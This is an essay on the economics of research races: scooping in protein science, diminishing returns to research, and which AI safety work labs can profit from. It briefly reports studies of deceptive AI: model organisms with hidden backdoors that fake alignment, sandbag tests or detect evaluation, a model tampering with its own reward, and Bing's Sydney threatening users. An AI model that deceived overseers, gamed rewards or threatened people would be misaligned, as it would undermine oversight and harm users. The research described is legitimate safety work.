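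| The team's choice | No rival | Rival seeks the thorough fix | Rival builds the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | 66.7 | 53.8 | 34.1 |
| Thorough fix | 83.3 | 45.5 | 19.2 |

A team with no rival would look for the thorough fix, but a team with a rival earns more from the patch whatever the rival does. Both teams therefore build the patch and expect $34.1 million each, though they could have expected $45.5 million each if both had looked for the thorough fix. As in Loury's race, a rival acts like a higher discount rate, which reduces the value of the slow project most.

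Bryan and Lemus also found the opposite distortion, in which firms favor difficult inventions because they can keep a larger share of the value. For example, a lab might choose a slow project worth $60 million over a faster one worth $100 million because it would keep half the value of the first and only a tenth of the value of the second.

Larger prizes don't necessarily correct either distortion. Doubling both rewards in the table would still leave the patch more attractive than the thorough fix. To change that, a funder would have to know what the thorough fix would be worth, even though nobody has produced one. Bryan and Lemus concluded that a policy can correct the direction of research only if it takes account of inventions that firms could have made but didn't. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, which Marginal Revolution (2017) posted, patents and prizes can even be worse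 than no policy.

### What the second team loses

In science, the prize is usually credit. A biologist who works out the shape of a natural protein can't patent it in the United States, but can gain citations, grants and a better job. Economists have often assumed that the first team to publish gets all the credit, just as the winner takes the whole prize in Loury's patent races.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures how much reward the second team gets, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 150,000 structures, most of them proteins. Journals require biologists to upload a structure before publishing it, and the archive usually keeps it hidden for two to six months. If two teams upload nearly the same protein before either structure becomes public, they were probably racing without knowing it. Hill and Stein found 1,611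 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

In one of them, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure a week earlier, and the archive released it two months earlier. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39.

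On average, the second team's paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner's, or 44% of the pair's total. It was only 2.6% less likely to be published, but nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Between papers in the same journal, the citation gap was only 4%, so most of the penalty seems to come from editors and reviewers who prefer new results. The scooped scientists' later work also received 20% fewer citations.

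Hill and Stein controlled for observable differences between teams, because better teams might win more races and also attract more citations for other reasons. They found that a team's experience and prestige did little to predict who would win. But fame did affect each team's share of the citations. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one received 65% of the pair's citations, while an obscure lab that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

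Scientists expect the penalty for coming second to be much worse than it is. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, respondents predicted that they would lose 59% of their citations if they came second. They also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, whereas the archive suggests it is about 3%.

These beliefs can make researchers hurry. Suppose six more months of checks would raise a paper's expected citations from 90 to 100. If coming second reduces a paper's citations by 21%, the checks are worthwhile unless the chance of being scooped in those months is above 48%. A researcher who believes the reduction is 59% will skip them if the chance is above 17%.

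### When to publish

Charles Darwin spent years deciding whether to publish a short account of natural selection or wait until he had a complete one. In 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a paper with much the same theory, and Darwin decided to publish a sketch of about a dozen pages.

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models the choice between publishing an idea now and developing it further. Two researchers each have the same idea at a random time and decide how long to work on it. Neither knows whether the other has had the idea until one of them publishes. Making both researchers better at having ideas can lower the quality of their work, because each worries more that the other is about to publish. Making them better at developing ideas raises the quality, because each extra month of work then adds more.

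In the 2013 version of the paper, Bobtcheff and colleagues also considered rivals of unequal ability. The researcher who tends to have ideas sooner can develop them for longer, because the slower rival is less of a threat. The slower researcher has to hurry, and if the faster one improves further, the slower one's work gets worse.

Firms that compete for patents face a similar choice. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) fits a model to the American seed industry of the late 1980s, in which the best research time was 43% longer than the time firms chose. But firms can also wait too long. While one firm perfects its invention, its rivals keep paying for research on the same thing, and nobody else can build on what that firm already knows.

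### Do the most important results get the least care?

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) predicts that scientists will rush the most promising projects and do them less well, because important projects attract rivals, who give a researcher a reason to finish early. Importance alone shouldn't change how long a researcher works on a project, since a more important result brings more credit whether the work is careful or careless.

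Structural biology is unusually suitable for testing this because the Protein Data Bank has scores for how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data, and these don't depend on the protein's importance. Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures. They estimated how promising each project had looked at the start by predicting its citations from facts already known then, such as the type of protein, its source organism and the number of earlier papers about it.

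They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th, leaving out structures from publicly funded groups that had less reason to race. The more promising projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a detected race, from a base of about 6%. Their scientists uploaded a structure two and a half months sooner after collecting the data, and its quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

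Promising proteins might simply be harder to work out. Hill and Stein tested this explanation in several ways:

- **Size.** Larger proteins are generally harder. Controlling for size reduced the quality gap by only about 10%.
- **Groups with less reason to race.** Structural-genomics groups receive public money to map a wide range of proteins, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. If difficulty explained the whole gap, their work should show the same gap as everyone else's. It showed a smaller one. The difference implies that competition lowered the quality of the most promising structures by about 0.4 standard deviations.
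- **Human proteins.** These attract more competition because they may have medical uses, but they are no more complex than other proteins. Their extra competition went with about two months less work and quality 0.2 standard deviations lower.
- **A survey experiment.** Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly varied whether a rival was likely. Those with a likely rival planned to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. An index of planned quality checks was 3.4% lower with a likely rival.

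The comparison with structural-genomics groups is probably the most informative of these, though it doesn't establish how much of the gap comes from competition. Even those groups did somewhat worse work on promising proteins. If this was because the proteins were harder, the 0.4 figure is about right, but if the groups were also racing a little, the figure is too low. The survey benefits from random assignment, but it measures what scientists say they would do. Answers from more than 8,000 researchers across ten fields mostly showed the same pattern, although a project's promise affected expected competition more in structural biology than elsewhere.

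Other teams later made up most of the lost quality by working out the same structures again. Improving a structure usually requires new crystals and a new experiment, and typically costs $120,000. Hill and Stein estimated that scientists had spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving structures that others had rushed. Rushing would be less wasteful if later researchers could add to the work. For example, if a biologist publishes a survey of 350 bird species a year early, others can add more species without repeating the first 350.

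### What may carry over to AI safety

These measurements come from biology, so applying them to AI safety is conjecture. Hill and Stein expect the same pattern in fields where researchers agree on which projects are promising, lose something by coming second, and do better work when they take longer. AI labs probably agree that models shouldn't cheat on their training tasks, but they may disagree about which failures will matter in five years. If so, crowding and haste should be worst on problems everyone can already see.

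AI researchers often post preprints, which are papers made public before a journal or conference has reviewed them. Most structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey rarely or never did this. A preprint establishes who was first, and it could reduce duplication by ending secrecy sooner. But preprints also make it easy to claim credit with a short early account, as Darwin did with his sketch, or with a result the team hasn't checked properly. The penalty for coming second may be smaller in AI than in biology, since much of the penalty in biology came from journals' preference for new results. But a small outside group that beats a famous lab might still get less than half the credit.

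Concern for its reputation can also give a lab reasons both to test a safety method thoroughly and to publish it quickly. The lab may look careless if the method later fails, but being first may help it recruit researchers and win customers. Which reason is stronger probably depends on how easily outsiders can test the method.

AI tools could speed up or delay publication. If Bobtcheff and colleagues' model applies, tools that mainly help teams find new ideas would make them publish sooner, and tools that mainly help teams develop those ideas would make them wait. A tool that did both could have either effect.

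The harm from rushing would depend on how easily others can improve the work. If a team releases its code and used a model that anyone can download, another team might repeat the experiment in days and extend it, as with the survey of birds. An experiment that requires a private model or an expensive training run is more like a protein crystal, because an outside team may have to start again or be unable to repeat it at all. A lab could also put a flawed method into use before anyone improves it, a harm that Hill and Stein's estimate for protein structures doesn't include.

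## How research fields run out of easy results

When rivals crowd into a field's best problems, they also use them up, so later researchers find less for the same work. Output per researcher can therefore fall because too many people are working at the same time or because earlier work has taken the easy results. These two causes look similar from the outside but call for different remedies.

### The idea production function

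Economists put both effects into one formula, the idea production function:

dA/dt = c × L^k × A^p

Here A is the stock of results so far, dA/dt is the number of new results per year, L is the number of researchers, and c sets the scale. Charles Jones introduced the formula in 1995 to explain economic growth. The exponent k is the λ in his later work with Williams.

As with λ, a k below 1 means congestion. If k is 0.75, twice as many researchers produce only 1.68 times as much (2^0.75), so each produces 16% less. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why research is prone to congestion. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many of the same goods, but a second copy of a research result is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks,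 do them at the same time and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones, however many people are available.

The exponent p describes how past results affect the rate of new ones. If p is above 0, each result makes the next easier to find, as a better microscope does. If p is below 0, each result makes the next harder to find, which is called fishing out. With p = −0.5, for example, a field that has quadrupled its stock of results finds new ones at half the old rate with the same staff.

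Suppose a field now has 16 times as many researchers as before and four times as many accumulated results, and each researcher produces results at half the earlier rate. Congestion alone could explain this decline (k = 0.75, p = 0), and so could fishing out alone (k = 1, p = −0.5). If the newcomers left, the remaining researchers would become as productive as the field's first researchers under congestion, but under fishing out they would still produce half as much, because the easy results would still be gone.

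Output per researcher can also fall because, as a field grows, newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute anything. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists this barrier along with the splitting of disciplines into narrow specialties.

### Why each record is harder to beat

American research employment grew sixfold over four decades, while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. Kortum (1997) explained this in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* by modeling research as a random search for techniques, in which an attempt counts as a breakthrough only if it beats the best technique so far.

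Breakthroughs become rarer even in the simplest model, where the quality of every attempt is drawn from the same distribution. The tenth attempt has a one-in-ten chance of being a record, meaning the best so far, and the thousandth has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Ten attempts produce 2.9 records on average (counting the first attempt as one), a hundred produce 5.2, and a thousand produce 7.5. For records to keep arriving at a steady pace, the number of attempts per year must grow by a constant percentage. Crowding doesn't cause this slowdown, since one person making a thousand attempts in a row would face the same odds.

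In Kortum's account, firms keep paying for this growing effort because patents become more valuable as the economy grows. Each patented invention also improves on the current technique by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. The average percentage holds steady only if very good techniques don't become too rare. Suppose one in 32 of the techniques that beat the current best is at least twice as good, however good the current best becomes. The quality of techniques then follows what statisticians call a Pareto distribution, and each new best technique is on average 25% better than the last. If there is instead a limit to how good techniques can be, improvements become smaller as well as rarer.

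### New ideas as combinations of old ones

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) argued, by contrast, that past results create more possibilities for future ones, because new ideas come from combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Each new idea can be paired with every existing one, so the number of combinations left to try grows faster than the number of discoveries. Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, while 100 can form 4,950.

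A field like this still has ideas to try, but it may not have enough people to try them. *Recombinant Growth* argues that growth is ultimately limited less by the supply of possible ideas than by the capacity to turn them into something usable. Twenty ideas can form 190 pairs, so a team that can test 20 pairs a year would need more than nine years to test them all.

Most combinations may be worthless, though, and Weitzman's count doesn't show how quickly the good ones become rare. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, combined Weitzman's model with Kortum's. He thought it odd that steady growth in Kortum's model depended on such a strong assumption about the best techniques. In Jones's model, excellent techniques become rare much faster than under a Pareto distribution, but researchers can choose any combination of ingredients. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand recipes, and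 20 allow about a million. The number of recipes rises so fast that steady growth can continue even though good recipes become very hard to find.

### A pool of twenty results

In a field with a fixed set of problems, each discovery leaves fewer results to find. Suppose the field contains 20 findable results, and ten teams working at a steady pace find 39% of the remaining results each year. (Each result has a discovery rate of 0.5 per year, and 1 − e^(−0.5) is 0.39.) The table compares this field with one that has twice the effort.

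| Year | Found with normal effort | Left in the pool | Found with double effort | Left in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

With normal effort, output falls by almost two-thirds between the first year and the third, even though the number of researchers and their skill stay the same. Doubling the effort raises the first year's output by 61% but the three-year total by only 22%. Someone who looked only at the larger field's third year would wrongly conclude that its researchers were incompetent.

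In a real field, some results are much easier than others, so the first years look even better compared with later ones. New tools can also bring more results within reach. *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which an AI agent is like a robot picking apples. The robot picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people had missed, and then its returns fall sharply until a taller robot arrives.

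Whether a field can use up its easy results too fast depends on congestion. If k were 1, 20 teams could find in one year what ten teams find in two, using the same number of team-years, and everyone would have the results sooner. With k = 0.75, doing two years' work in one takes about 25 teams, and doing three years' work in one takes about 43. In the three-year case, the field uses about 43 team-years to get results that ten teams would have produced with 30.

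Racing teams have a reason to hurry because, as in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, a team that leaves a problem open can expect to get little of its value. Suppose each result is worth $10 million and loses 5% of its value for every year of delay. A team that owned all the problems would lose only $500,000 by leaving a result until next year. One of ten equal teams would lose about $9 million, because it has only a one-in-ten chance of finding that result later. It will therefore spend a great deal to work faster.

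### Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, made the best-known attempt to measure the decline. To count researchers consistently across industries and decades, they divided research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers that all the spending, including spending on equipment, could have hired. They defined research productivity as an industry's rate of progress divided by this number.

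The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, a trend known as Moore's law. Keeping that pace took 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as it had at the start, so research productivity fell by almost 7% a year. Research productivity for corn, soybean, cotton and wheat yields fell by about 5% a year on average. In the drug industry, research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2015, but the number of new drugs approved each year didn't quite double, so each researcher produced about a fifth as many.

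One objection is that, for chips and crops, progress in these calculations means a growth rate. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, asks why that should be the benchmark. The production function shows how much depends on the choice. If A grows at a steady rate, then

k × (growth rate of L) = (1 − p) × (growth rate of A)

Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%. With k = 1, this makes p about 0.8, well above zero. Each generation of chips made it easier to add another million transistors, but not easy enough for the same number of people to keep doubling the total. Research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' sense falls whenever p is below 1, but fishing out in the strict sense requires p below 0. Crops meet this stricter condition, since p is about −2 if yields grow by 1.5% a year and this takes 5% more research each year.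 The objection doesn't apply to the drug figures, because they count drugs rather than percentage growth.

The calculations for single industries also leave out new fields. Research on vacuum tubes could have become hopeless without harming electronics, because engineers moved to transistors. Bloom and colleagues therefore examined individual firms, which can switch to new products, and the whole American economy, and found that research productivity fell in both. The country's research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, yet productivity growth was lower at the end of that period than at the beginning. This is reasonable evidence that new fields haven't made up for the old ones. However, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, the statistical evidence that measured research effort affects the economy's productivity at all is remarkably weak.

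Misattributed effort is probably the hardest problem to fix. A chip company's research budget pays for some work unrelated to chip density, while density depends partly on discoveries the company never paid for. If the counted effort grows faster than the effort that raised density, research productivity will seem to fall faster than it did. A related problem affects drug research. When a patent expires, the drug becomes cheap but works as well as before, and any new treatment for the same illness has to improve on it. Scannell argues in a chapter published by the OECD that this discourages research in areas that already have good generic drugs, even if ideas there are no harder to find.

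### Estimates for software and AI

Software should be easier to measure, because researchers can run an old algorithm and a new one on the same task. Most studies estimate the returns to research, r = k / (1 − p). In a steadily growing field, r is the growth rate of the results divided by the growth rate of the research. Doubling the research eventually makes software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

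*Estimating Idea Production* has its best data on the chess program Stockfish, for which it estimates r at 0.83. Its estimates for other kinds of software are too uncertain to narrow down r much. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research effort in three areas of AI, including language models, by counting published papers, and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The table shows 90% intervals from both works.

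| Field | 90% interval for r | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.4 | *Estimating Idea Production* |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.7 | *Estimating Idea Production* |
| Linear programming | 0.25 to 3.1 | *Estimating Idea Production* |
| Solvers for logic problems | 1.3 to 6.9 | *Estimating Idea Production* |
| Language models | 1.1 to 3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |

The estimate also depends on the method. When Ho and Whitfill measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead of by papers, r came out slightly below 1. They calculated that if computing power stopped growing and only the number of researchers rose, the effective return would be about a third as large, because more people would be sharing the same chips. That would look much like congestion. Nobody knows how far extra researchers can make up for scarce chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent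 an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of their model to data from four labs and got different answers.

The rate of progress is disputed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts r at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort behind them have both roughly tripled each year. But the estimates of efficiency growth it lists range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on model size and which parts of training are included. If research effort triples each year, r would be about 0.4 at the low end of that range and 2.1 at the high end. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured gain may come from better data, or from a few changes that help mainly at large scale, rather than from a steady supply of new algorithms.

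Even an exact value of r would not distinguish congestion from fishing out. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and gets figures equivalent to k = 1.4 and p = −0.01. Taken literally, these figures mean that AI research has no congestion, since doubling the researchers would multiply output by 2.6, and that past results make almost no difference to new ones. But k = 0.7 and p = 0.5 give nearly the same r and describe a badly congested field in which each result makes the next one easier. When effort and results have both grown steadily for years, the data mostly determine r rather than k and p separately.

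Older studies that estimated the two exponents separately also disagree. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists studies, many based on patents, whose estimates range from 0.10 to 0.85 for k and from 0.02 to 1.44 for p. These estimates support congestion but not fishing out in the strict sense, which would require a negative p.

Trammell suggests an experiment that would separate the two. Researchers would give the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, to larger and larger groups of AI agents for the same length of time. Every group would start with the same stock of results, so any fall in output per agent would come mostly from congestion. A similar test for safety research would need a problem where progress is as easy to score, and alignment subfields vary widely in whether they have one.

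## Which safety results a lab can turn to its own advantage

A field runs out of easy results sooner when many teams work on it, and labs have more reason to staff some fields than others. A method that makes a chatbot more helpful can pay for itself within months, while a proof about AI systems that nobody has built yet may never earn its author anything. Nobody has measured the capture share of different kinds of safety research, so one has to infer it from the ways a lab can profit.

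### How safety research pays

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers three ways a lab can profit from safety research: a more useful product, a better reputation and readiness for regulation. A lab can also benefit from lower liability and from avoiding a ruinous disaster.

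Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much better at doing what users ask, which a lab can charge for. Rivals can copy the method, though each has to collect ratings and tune its own model, so the first lab gets some lead time.

A reputation for safety may attract more customers and better researchers to a lab. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney and threatened users. Part of the gain from a good reputation is business stealing, because a researcher who joins one lab because of its safety papers might have done equally useful work at another.

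China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce regulatory measures such as safety evaluations and disclosure rules, according to Bengio and colleagues. A lab that has its tests ready can comply sooner, and a lab that designs the tests can influence what regulators ask for. But evidence that models deceive people may also lead to rules the lab would rather avoid.

**Liability.** A lab whose research prevents accidents pays less in damages, provided that victims could have shown who was responsible. Bengio and colleagues point out that this is often difficult because developers, app makers and users all share responsibility for what an AI system does. Liability can even discourage research, since a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if the company had already documented the danger.

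**Survival.** Suppose a disaster would destroy a lab worth $300 billion and cost everyone else $2.7 trillion. A method that cuts the yearly chance of this disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $300 million a year to the lab and $3 billion to the world, so the capture share is 10%. If the disaster were ten times as costly, the share would fall to 1%, because the lab can't lose more than its own value. Even so, $300 million would pay for a large research team. The lab gains less if the disaster is more likely to come from another company's model.

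The lab that publishes a safety method first gets most of the credit, but any lab that uses the method, including one that copied it, gets the better product or the lower risk of disaster. A lab therefore has more reason to wait for a rival to find a method when the gain comes from using it.

### What three labs published up to 2024

Delaney and colleagues wanted to help outside funders avoid paying for research that labs would do anyway. They collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the one category that fitted it best.

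Human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers. Another 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. Robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in unusual situations or under attack, made up 13%, and safety evaluations 11%. Only one paper (1%) was about model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the fault and test remedies. No paper was mainly about multi-agent safety, the study of risks that arise when AI systems interact, and none was about control.

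For each category, Delaney and colleagues then asked how the research would affect a company's reputation, its position with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Work on human feedback helps with all three, while work on model organisms helps with none. Customers rarely notice model organism research, a headline about a deliberately deceptive model could alarm them, and the findings might encourage regulation or lawsuits. The models are also simpler than the lab's best ones, so the lab learns little from them about improving its products.

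Multi-agent safety has some commercial value, because customers want agents that work well with others. But when a failure involves several companies' systems, it may be unclear whom to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent it. Safety by design is research into new kinds of AI system whose safety is easier to prove or check. It would take years to produce useful results and probably wouldn't improve any current product.

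Delaney and colleagues therefore expected labs to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design unless others paid for the work. They expected more research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model).

The paper counts are a rough guide to what labs were doing. Labs don't publish everything, and they have a particular reason to withhold robustness research that could help attackers. Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the study, calls counting papers crude because it ignores their quality. In the comments, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said the data missed about half of the company's interpretability work, and thought the human-feedback category was so broad that it covered almost any paper about aligning a trained model. Oscar Delaney replied that the missing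 papers had neither the right keywords in their titles nor a link on the company's website, and that adding them afterwards would treat the companies inconsistently.

The same search rules excluded Google DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between agents, so the count of zero for multi-agent safety was too low. The count for model organisms also depends on how one sorts the papers. In their discussion of power-seeking, Delaney and colleagues include a 2024 experiment in which a model tampered with its own reward, though they say it overlaps with model organisms.

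The incentive analysis relies on judgement, and some of its arguments could support the opposite conclusion. Another commenter pointed out that if researchers tried to produce misaligned models and found it difficult, this would weaken the case for regulation. A lab that expects such a result has less to fear from the research.

### How the forecast held up

Research on model organisms grew quickly. *AuditBench* (2026) lists models that have hidden backdoors, fake good behaviour during training, deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, or can tell when someone is evaluating them. Some came from Anthropic and others from researchers outside the labs. *AuditBench* adds a suite of models with hidden behaviours, which researchers can use to compare detection methods.

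By October 2026, researchers were paying attention to the quality of the models they use as test subjects. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes ways to make these models more realistic and cites evidence that interpretability findings from them depend strongly and unpredictably on how they were trained.

Delaney and colleagues had allowed for an exception at Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered the approach. But they don't seem to have foreseen that model organisms would become useful to a lab. To check its next model for hidden goals, a lab needs methods for finding them, and it can test those methods on a model with a planted goal. In one such exercise in 2025, three of four teams found the planted goal. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), Anthropic also used automated auditing agents to look for deception and hidden goals in Claude Opus 4 before releasing it. Model organisms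 therefore now help labs with evaluations, which labs have more reason to pay for.

The forecast for multi-agent safety was partly right. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint fund of up to $10 million for outside researchers and cited the company's own recent papers on how agents interact and on traps that could catch them online, so the company clearly hadn't ignored the subject. But $10 million is a small sum for a fund with several backers, and Google DeepMind said that no lab could solve the problem alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, which announces the same fund, predicts that market forces will solve some of the problems and leave others unsolved, which is close to what Delaney and colleagues predicted.

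The forecast for safety by design is harder to judge because a later count of lab papers, by Strauss and colleagues, stops in March 2025 and has no category for it. The British government's Safeguarded AI programme had £59 million for this kind of research, so the field could grow without much help from the labs.

### Which kinds of research should be crowded

The table rates seven kinds of safety research by how much of the benefit a lab can keep. The ratings are judgements based on the incentives described above. The last column shows what we would expect if labs cared only about profit and the research had no deadline.

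| Research | Capture share | Spillover | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback training | High | Medium | Crowded, especially on methods that work soon |
| Misuse safeguards | High for everyday misuse, low for rare disasters | High | Crowded on everyday misuse, too little on disasters |
| Evaluations | Medium | High | Many tests, but too few strict ones |
| Interpretability | Low to medium | High | Too little |
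| Demonstrations of misalignment | Low, sometimes negative | High | Too little, except where labs need them for audits |
| Multi-agent safety | Medium for one company's agents, low for agents of different companies | High | Too little on agents of different companies |
| Theory | Very low | Possibly very high | Far too little |

**Feedback training** improves the product directly, and the lab keeps part of the benefit because competitors can't easily copy its data and tuning. But the category also includes methods such as debate, which may need years of work before they are useful. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer the quicker methods, so labs could crowd into one part of the field while neglecting another.

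**Misuse safeguards** protect a lab from embarrassment when they stop its chatbot from producing insults or criminal advice. But if a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be the lab's customers. Labs may keep their safeguards secret from attackers, so they may duplicate more of one another's work than their papers show.

**Evaluations** are in steady demand. Companies' frontier safety frameworks commonly include tests for dangerous abilities, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Anyone can reuse a published test, so spillover is high. But a lab benefits most from a test that its own model will pass. Delaney and colleagues worried that this incentive would lead labs to make their tests too easy, and that outside testers who depend on the labs for business would share it.

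**Interpretability** can help a lab understand its models and eventually improve them, though it is hard to predict how. It impresses potential recruits more than customers. This suggests a modest capture share, so profit alone doesn't explain well why interpretability was the second-largest category in the 2024 count.

**Demonstrations of misalignment** inform every lab, regulator and user about a danger, but the lab that publishes them risks bad publicity. That lab captures a larger share of the benefit when it can also use the demonstrations to test its auditing tools.

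**Multi-agent safety** is profitable for a lab when one company runs all the agents. A lab that sells a team of coding agents will lose customers if the agents keep undoing each other's work. But if two shops' pricing agents learn to keep prices high together, shoppers pay more and neither shop has a reason to complain.

**Theory** includes safety by design and attempts to define ideas such as agency mathematically. Its uses are distant and hard to predict, like those of the basic research that Nelson thought firms would neglect. In the earlier example of a $1 billion result, no teams entered at a capture share of 2%, and too many entered at 20%. If theory is like the first case and feedback training like the second, labs could waste money on feedback training while doing no work on theory. A team could still pursue a theoretical result worth far more than $1 billion, despite its low capture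 share.

A larger count of papers gives this reasoning some support. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. On misinformation and related abuses such as spam, which mostly harm people other than the lab's customers, they found 53 university papers and only 8 company papers, after adjusting for shared authorship. On accuracy problems such as invented facts and coding errors, which annoy the lab's customers, they found 28 university papers and 24 company papers. The universities had published more than twice as many papers on generative AI overall, so accuracy made up a larger share of the companies' research than of the universities'.

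These numbers are approximate because they come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts. Companies may also study misinformation without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have good reason to keep evidence of such harms private, because it could expose them to lawsuits.

### When a lab sells its model to competing firms

Many businesses use a model that another company has trained. That company may get paid for safety even if it doesn't suffer when something goes wrong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers rather than the provider's.

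The provider first decides how much safety data to train its model on, and then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm can add safety training of its own before it competes for customers. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety data, including a baseline of 1 that the model starts with, and k is the data the firm adds. The firm would still pay a if the model were perfectly trained, and b sets the cost of the model's mistakes. The exponent β describes how quickly more data reduces mistakes, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well the provider's general data suits the firm's particular task.

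Competition leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs and so helps it take customers from its rivals, which is another case of business stealing. If there are five firms, β is 1, and their products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for a safety level 53% higher than the one that would maximise the industry's profit. That target is 3% below the level that would be best for firms and consumers together. If the products are more alike (0.8), the target is 9% above the level that would be best for both.

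But more competition can also reduce safety, because it lowers profits and so leaves each firm with fewer sales to protect. Going from two firms to ten, with products at 0.5, reduces the safety level each firm aims for by about a third.

The provider's safety training helps every firm, but the provider keeps only the part of the benefit it can collect in fees. If the firms pay a flat subscription and both sides have equal bargaining power, the provider keeps half of the benefit, which is a capture share of 0.5 within the industry.

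Suppose ten firms each want a safety level (k + n^ρ) of 6, ρ is 0.5, and each unit of data costs $1 million. The provider spends $5.25 million and each firm adds $3.5 million, for a total of $40.25 million. If the provider spent $24 million instead, each firm would need to add only $1 million, and the chatbots would be just as safe for a total of $34 million. The provider's underspending causes duplication because ten firms pay separately for work that the provider could have done once. If there are enough firms, however, the provider may do all the safety training itself, and any underspending then makes the chatbots less safe.

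Tsoy also considered several changes to the market:

- **More providers.** If switching providers is costly, competition between them lowers their fees but doesn't change how much anyone spends on safety.
- **Shared liability.** Moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider has no effect on safety, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost.
- **New penalties.** These increase safety spending if more training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise they can reduce it by making the whole business less profitable.
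- **Minimum standards.** These don't reduce safety spending in the model, but very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to stop using AI.

The model covers everyday mistakes, such as offensive answers and bad advice, but not catastrophic risks. Its main measure of what is best for firms and consumers also leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers. The finding that competition can produce plenty of safety spending therefore applies only to harms that cost the seller money. The finding also concerns training for a particular product. Research that also helps rival providers would probably have a lower capture share, because the provider doing it can't charge its rivals' customers.

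### Values and staff preferences

Labs don't choose research only for profit. According to Delaney and colleagues, reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for the founders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers in the 2024 count, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history might explain this better than general commercial incentives do. Strauss and colleagues, who are more critical of the labs, attribute the labs' focus on aligning and testing models partly to commercial motives and partly to concern about existential risk.

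Staff may have some influence over what gets researched, even at a lab whose managers care mainly about profit. A sought-after researcher can choose an employer that allows work on a favourite problem, so permission to do that work becomes part of what a lab offers to recruit them.

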